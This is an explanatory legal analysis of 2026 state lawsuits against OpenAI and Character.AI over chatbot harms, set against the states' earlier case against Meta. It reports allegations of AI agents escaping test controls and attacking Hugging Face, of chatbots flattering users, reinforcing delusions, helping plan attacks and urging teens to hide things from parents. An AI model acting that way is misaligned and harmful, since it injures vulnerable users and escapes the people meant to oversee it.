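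Kentucky had obtained company documents before it sued, but much of Florida's case relies on OpenAI's public statements, press reports and published studies. Florida pleaded everything except OpenAI's statements "upon information and belief", the usual wording for facts that a plaintiff expects to prove later.

Florida wants damages and a ruling that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. According to EPIC's summary, it also asks the court to stop OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent, and from presenting ChatGPT as safe. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would restrain OpenAI while the case continues. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology policy, lists the matter as under deliberation.

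OpenAI answered that its models had repeatedly urged the suspects in two shootings to seek help from mental health professionals. It also said it works continuously to detect harmful intent and limit misuse. Uthmeier is separately conducting a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT advised a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025, KIOA reported.

### The eight-state suits

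The eight attorneys general who sued on 14 October acted together but filed separately. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out that all but Arizona's are Republicans. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents.

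The states also cited the Hugging Face break-in. One of them called OpenAI's systems "cyberhacking agents", and Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Consumer protection laws do not usually deal with such dangers, but the states connect them to deception by arguing that OpenAI misled people into believing it tested its products adequately.

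Besides civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, the states want some control over OpenAI's research. Platformer quotes a Reuters report that they asked the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) mentions such a restriction in only "some" of the demands, so the eight complaints may differ on this point. The states' case against Meta was about features the company had already released, while this order would limit what OpenAI could develop. A judge would also have to decide what counts as alignment, for which researchers have no agreed test.

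OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted policies that applied to the entire industry, "not just one company". Meta made a similar appeal after its settlement. In August, OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. The Associated Press noted that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that launch. If the new version works, a court has less reason to order further changes for teenagers, although the states can still seek penalties for earlier incidents. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

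These cases joined many private lawsuits. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) counts around 80 injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI. It lists Pennsylvania among the states suing OpenAI, but the complaint it links to appears to concern Character.AI.

### Oregon and California

Oregon's complaint was filed late enough to challenge ChatGPT for Teens directly. Attorney General Dan Rayfield alleged that teenagers could easily bypass its safeguards and that it did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). OpenAI requires a parent's consent for users aged 13 to 17, but Rayfield alleged that the company often fails to confirm it. He told OPB that no particular incident in Oregon led to the suit. A deception claim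 generally does not require one, but a local incident would have given a jury something more concrete to consider.

Rayfield wants stronger safeguards and $2.035 billion, the figure given in the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). That is about $480 per Oregon resident, slightly more than New Mexico won from Meta in court, though Oregon's figure is only a demand. OpenAI did not immediately respond to OPB, but it has said in the past that keeping communities safe is a "top priority".

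California sued the day before Oregon, over how OpenAI tests its models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled such tests. According to Bonta, the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

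Bonta accused OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, California sued with far less internal evidence than it had against Meta. Bonta wants a judge to impose safeguards, fine the company and make it give up profits from the alleged conduct. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since July.

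### Links to the Meta case

Kentucky's suit has the clearest connection to the Meta litigation. Coleman's office helped lead the Meta investigation and took part in the Oakland trial. LexisNexis lists Kentucky's outside lawyers against Character Technologies, Linda Singer and Chelsea Monroe of Motley Rice, as lawyers for New Mexico in its case against Meta. The firm represented New Mexico in the jury trial.

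Several of the offices now suing OpenAI also sued Meta. Arizona, California, Idaho, Kansas and Nebraska signed the joint federal complaint in 2023, according to the Missouri Attorney General at the time, while Florida and Montana sued separately. This does not show that they reused the same strategy or staff, and Iowa and Kentucky chose different outside firms.

Platformer calls New Mexico's case the "template" for the eight October suits. In each, a state accuses a company of selling a dangerous product while assuring the public that it was safe. But the comparison is the newsletter's own, and states brought similar deception claims against tobacco companies decades earlier. The August 2025 letter is better evidence of a direct influence, because in it the attorneys general themselves described social media as a mistake they did not intend to repeat.

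Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's attorney general when the state joined the 2023 complaint against Meta, has taken the approach into private practice. In November 2026 he sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on behalf of four nonprofit groups, over incidents in which AI agents acted outside human control. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same California statute that Bonta used against Meta and now uses against OpenAI. It seeks court orders but no penalties, and because it names five developers, OpenAI cannot object that it is the only target.

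## Where the method fits chatbots and where it may fail

Section 230 protected many of Instagram's features because they arranged posts that other people had written. A chatbot writes its own replies, so its maker has a weaker claim to that protection. But the maker can argue more directly than Meta that a state is punishing speech. In most cases, the states also have much less evidence from inside the company than they had against Meta.

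### Safety promises and internal evidence

A deception claim needs a statement precise enough to be false. OpenAI's praise of its "industry-leading" protections is probably too vague, and so may be Altman's comparison of ChatGPT to a team of experts. The states could better target OpenAI's assurance that it strictly controlled its tests and its rule that teenagers need a parent's consent. A court can check the consent rule against records of how often the company confirmed consent.

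States can also sue over what a company fails to disclose. Kentucky alleges that Character Technologies did not disclose that its chatbots could assure children they were real, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Lawyers at O'Melveny, a firm that advises companies facing such investigations, wrote the article.

The companies' best reply is that nobody reasonably expects a chatbot to be free of errors, especially when it displays a warning. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 defamation case, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI partly because ChatGPT had warned the user that it could be wrong. That reasoning helps the companies against Florida's claim about factual mistakes, but it helps less against claims about suicide, because a parent who reads that ChatGPT makes mistakes does not learn that it might discuss methods of self-harm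 with a child.

The states' case against Meta relied heavily on the company's internal research and messages, as EPIC noted after the settlement. The fullest chatbot document to become public also came from Meta, a leaked set of guidelines on conversations with children. Mondaq's *Meta Platforms, Inc.'s AI Policies Under Investigation* reports that the guidelines ran to 200 pages and led Senator Josh Hawley to open an investigation. The guidelines are strong evidence of what Meta's staff approved, but not of what OpenAI knew.

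Much of the public evidence about OpenAI comes from the company itself. Lawdragon (2026) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a week-old ChatGPT update that it described as "overly supportive but disingenuous". That August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In October, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

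These disclosures help the states prove that OpenAI knew of the risks. They also help OpenAI, because it disclosed the kind of figures that the states accused Meta of withholding. To match the Meta case, the states need records showing that OpenAI's staff knew of a danger before the company told the public, or thought it was worse than the company admitted. The 42-state subpoena could produce those records.

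### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that "another information content provider" supplied. The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. On a plain reading, a company whose model composes a reply is at least partly responsible for it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. The law's two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it does not cover generative AI.

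A company can argue that its model only recombines what other people wrote, in response to a user's request, much as a search engine shows extracts from websites. The argument is reasonable when a chatbot quotes a web page, and it has some force on Character.AI, where users design many of the characters. It is weak when a chatbot writes a new message to a teenager about his own plans, because no outside author wrote that message.

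Unfairness claims may therefore get further against chatbot makers than they did against Meta. The states object to ChatGPT's agreeable manner and to characters that imitate friends, and in both cases the companies shaped what their own products say.

Section 230 can bar deception claims. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action that accused Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe when it contained fraudulent cryptocurrency apps. The judge held that Section 230 barred the claims but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. A chatbot maker would find it harder to use the ruling, because the danger in that case came from other companies' apps, while the alleged danger of a chatbot is in what the maker's own model writes.

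### Free speech after Garcia

Character Technologies chose a different defence in the first major case. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long exchanges with a chatbot. The company asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* reports that the company argued courts had consistently rejected claims against media companies over harmful speech, even speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that a ruling for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech.

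On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* proceed. The company had compared its chatbots to other protected media. Conway answered that the decision depended on how they were similar, which the company had not explained, Courthouse News reported. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". But she let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' words, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. Conway therefore left open whether chatbot output is speech, although many accounts say she ruled that it is not.

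Another part of the ruling matters as much to attorneys general. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that a claim under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act survived. Florida now uses the same law against OpenAI.

Several free speech specialists think Conway was wrong. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling "misses the mark". The law professor Eric Goldman was also critical, and suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that defence lawyers would read the phrase "at this stage" as an invitation to try again on summary judgment.

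The disagreement is partly about whether speech needs a human speaker. The Colorado law clinic TLPC told the court that a model generates text by statistical methods, without human intent or anything to express. The digital rights group EFF replied that the output can reflect choices made by developers and users, and that the government could ban chatbots that criticise it if their output had no protection. EFF's warning is a persuasive reason to give chatbot output some protection, but protected speech can still lead to liability, as in defamation cases.

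No appeals court reviewed the ruling. The case reportedly settled along with similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas (midwesterncitizen, *When Chatbots Talk*). A trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts, so state judges hearing the new cases can disagree with it.

Later decisions have added little on this point. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself after using ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that his reasons concerned the overlap with cases in state court. In July a judge ordered Google to defend a suit by Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield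 OpenAI In Shooting Suit* shows that in October the widow of a man killed at Florida State University was still arguing in federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI.

The states can avoid much of this dispute if they concentrate on advertising, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. They face more legal risk when they ask a judge to control what a chatbot says. An order requiring a company to check ages or alert parents is easier to defend than one forbidding its chatbot to agree with a user's delusions. The First Amendment can also block measures meant to protect children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Critics of the chatbot suits cite that ruling in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over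 Online Speech*.

### Users who were already in crisis

OpenAI's clearest response on causation came in a private lawsuit. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, say that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. In November 2025, OpenAI responded that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. The company said a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

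A history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT, but the chatbot may still have made a difference, since people already at risk may be the most easily influenced. The 100 referrals show that the safeguard worked repeatedly, but also that the system kept talking to a user it had repeatedly identified as being in danger.

The link is even weaker when the victim is someone other than the user. In the Florida State case, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

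A deception claim avoids part of this problem. A state could lose the argument over Raine's death and still prove that OpenAI misled parents about its safeguards. It could not avoid causation so easily in an unfairness, negligence or public nuisance claim, where it would need evidence about users as a group, such as whether long conversations with an agreeable chatbot make delusions worse. One chat log, though evidence of what the chatbot wrote, is not enough to establish how often such conversations cause harm.

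### Children's data

COPPA could apply more directly to chatbots than to social media. Children tell chatbots about their families, health and fears, and the law covers these details when the company stores them with an account or another identifier. A child may also type "I'm 11", which is better evidence of age than the reports from other users that the states cited against Meta. The company can reply that no employee read the message, and that processing it with software does not give the company the actual knowledge the law requires.

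The states need not prove that a company trained a model on children's data, because collecting it without parental consent is already a violation. Whether the company trained on it matters more to the remedy. In 2022 the FTC made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, delete data it had collected from children through a diet app and destroy any algorithms built with it. A similar order against a chatbot maker could be far more expensive than a fine, because removing one group's data from a finished model may require retraining it. In 2025 the FTC said that a company needs separate parental consent before it discloses a child's data to others for training AI.

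COPPA does not cover teenagers aged 13 and over, including Raine and Garcia's son. A COPPA claim would also take the attorneys general out of the state courts they have chosen. Kentucky avoided this by relying on state law.

### What the Meta settlement leaves open

The Meta settlement's product terms cover Facebook and Instagram and exclude products whose primary function is AI or chatbots. A separate chatbot app from Meta would therefore fall outside the two-hour limit and the night block. A chatbot built into Instagram is harder to classify, because Instagram's primary function is not AI.

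The release does not protect other companies, and EPIC points out that the settlement does not directly affect the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts. As part of the release, the states gave up specified claims under COPPA and similar state laws over the data Meta needs to detect users under 13, and Meta's promise to build its detection model depends on that release, according to ComplexDiscovery. An AI company that agrees to estimate children's ages will probably ask for the same protection, since it too would have to process children's data to do so.

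Under another clause, the settlement has no value as precedent outside the settling states. Even without that clause, the settlement could not bind another court, because it decides no legal question. Attorneys general can still use its terms as a starting point for negotiations. On the day of the settlement, Phil Weiser of Colorado said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

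Some of the terms would also work poorly for chatbots. A daily time limit suits an app that profits from scrolling, but a teenager may use ChatGPT for two hours of homework, and a dangerous conversation could last only ten minutes. Age checks, outside audits and alerts to parents fit chatbots better.

### When the defendant cannot pay

Meta can easily afford its instalments, but Character Technologies went bankrupt the same year Kentucky sued it. On 14 October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case asking that any sale of the business protect children and consumers, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

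Bankruptcy law pauses most lawsuits against a company but lets a state continue a case that enforces its consumer laws. The state can win an order to change the product and have a court set the penalty, but to collect the money it must file a claim in the bankruptcy alongside other creditors. If the company is liquidated under Chapter 7, penalties that do not compensate anyone are paid after ordinary unsecured debts, so the state may receive nothing.

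The attorneys general therefore focused on what a buyer would acquire. Character Technologies holds private conversations in which adults and children discussed their mental health and relationships. The states warned that the company's voluntary restrictions on minors were incomplete and that a new owner could reverse them. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) adds that the chatbots encouraged children to hide content from their parents. The states reserved the right to oppose any sale or bankruptcy plan.

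Kentucky also sued the two founders, which is an advantage because they may have money even if the company does not. Conway let Garcia pursue a richer defendant, Google, over its alleged role in helping to develop the technology, but Kentucky did not sue Google.

### Eight suits or one coalition

Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, while eight sued OpenAI in October 2026. The smaller group does not seem to reflect a lack of interest in chatbots, given how many attorneys general signed the Character.AI notice that same day. Signing a notice costs much less than running a lawsuit, though, and many offices may be waiting for the results of the New York-led investigation.

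Separate suits in state courts spread the legal risk, as they did against Meta, and may reach trial sooner than the federal case did. But each office has to fund its own case, and OpenAI can settle first with the states that ask for the least. Eight judges could also issue conflicting orders about the same product. Almost none of the eight attorneys general are Democrats, which makes it easier to call the suits political, although California and Oregon have since sued under Democratic attorneys general.

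New Mexico won $942 million from Meta by suing alone. More than half came from a judge's finding that Meta had created a public nuisance, which he compared to air pollution, Fortune reported. Florida and California also make nuisance claims against OpenAI. But New Mexico has to wait for its money. Meta said it would appeal and asked to post a $1.8 billion bond to stop the state collecting during the appeal, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Meta settles with 52 AGs for $17B*. A state senator, Crystal Brantley, asked why New Mexico would not have been "better off" with the other states. The state's lawyer replied that its court order and the multistate settlement require some of the same changes.

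Weiser argued for the coalition, telling Ortutay, Chan and Paul that the settlement went "well beyond what any court has ordered". That is true of the time limits, but getting them took a large group of states with a trial under way. Eight states suing separately can offer OpenAI less in return for concessions, because a deal with them would leave most states free to sue.

### Pre-emption and the case for legislation

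Congress could weaken the states' position by overriding their laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. A late draft exempted laws on unfair or deceptive practices if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. OpenAI could have used that condition to challenge almost any large penalty. When the idea returned that November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, Bloomberg Law reported.

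President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and this one targeted laws written for AI. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt burdensome state AI laws while letting states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) states that "No law has an AI exemption," and none of these federal measures displaces an ordinary consumer protection statute.

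The remedies states seek are more vulnerable to federal preemption than the consumer laws they sue under. If a judge used a consumer law to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models, as some of the eight states want, the company could fairly argue that the state was regulating AI research through a lawsuit. A future federal law might well forbid states from doing that while still allowing ordinary deception claims.

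Many attorneys general would prefer a federal law on children's safety. When Marty Jackley of South Dakota announced his state's share of the Meta money, he said that "Washington should have dealt with" the issue, according to The Dakota Scout's *South Dakota enters settlement with Facebook over child targeting*. Two months after the settlement, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to strengthen online protections for minors, Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* reported. A federal statute would cover every company and not expire after ten years. It would also address OpenAI's complaint that the states are singling it out.

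Other critics object to making rules through settlements. Calvert reports the complaint that the Meta deal contains terms "the government could never legislate" because the First Amendment would forbid them, and that it amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation". A company that faces enormous penalties may accept limits on speech that a court would have struck down, and its users have no say in the settlement. This objection is stronger for chatbots than for Instagram's time limits, because a settlement with OpenAI could determine what a chatbot may tell its users.
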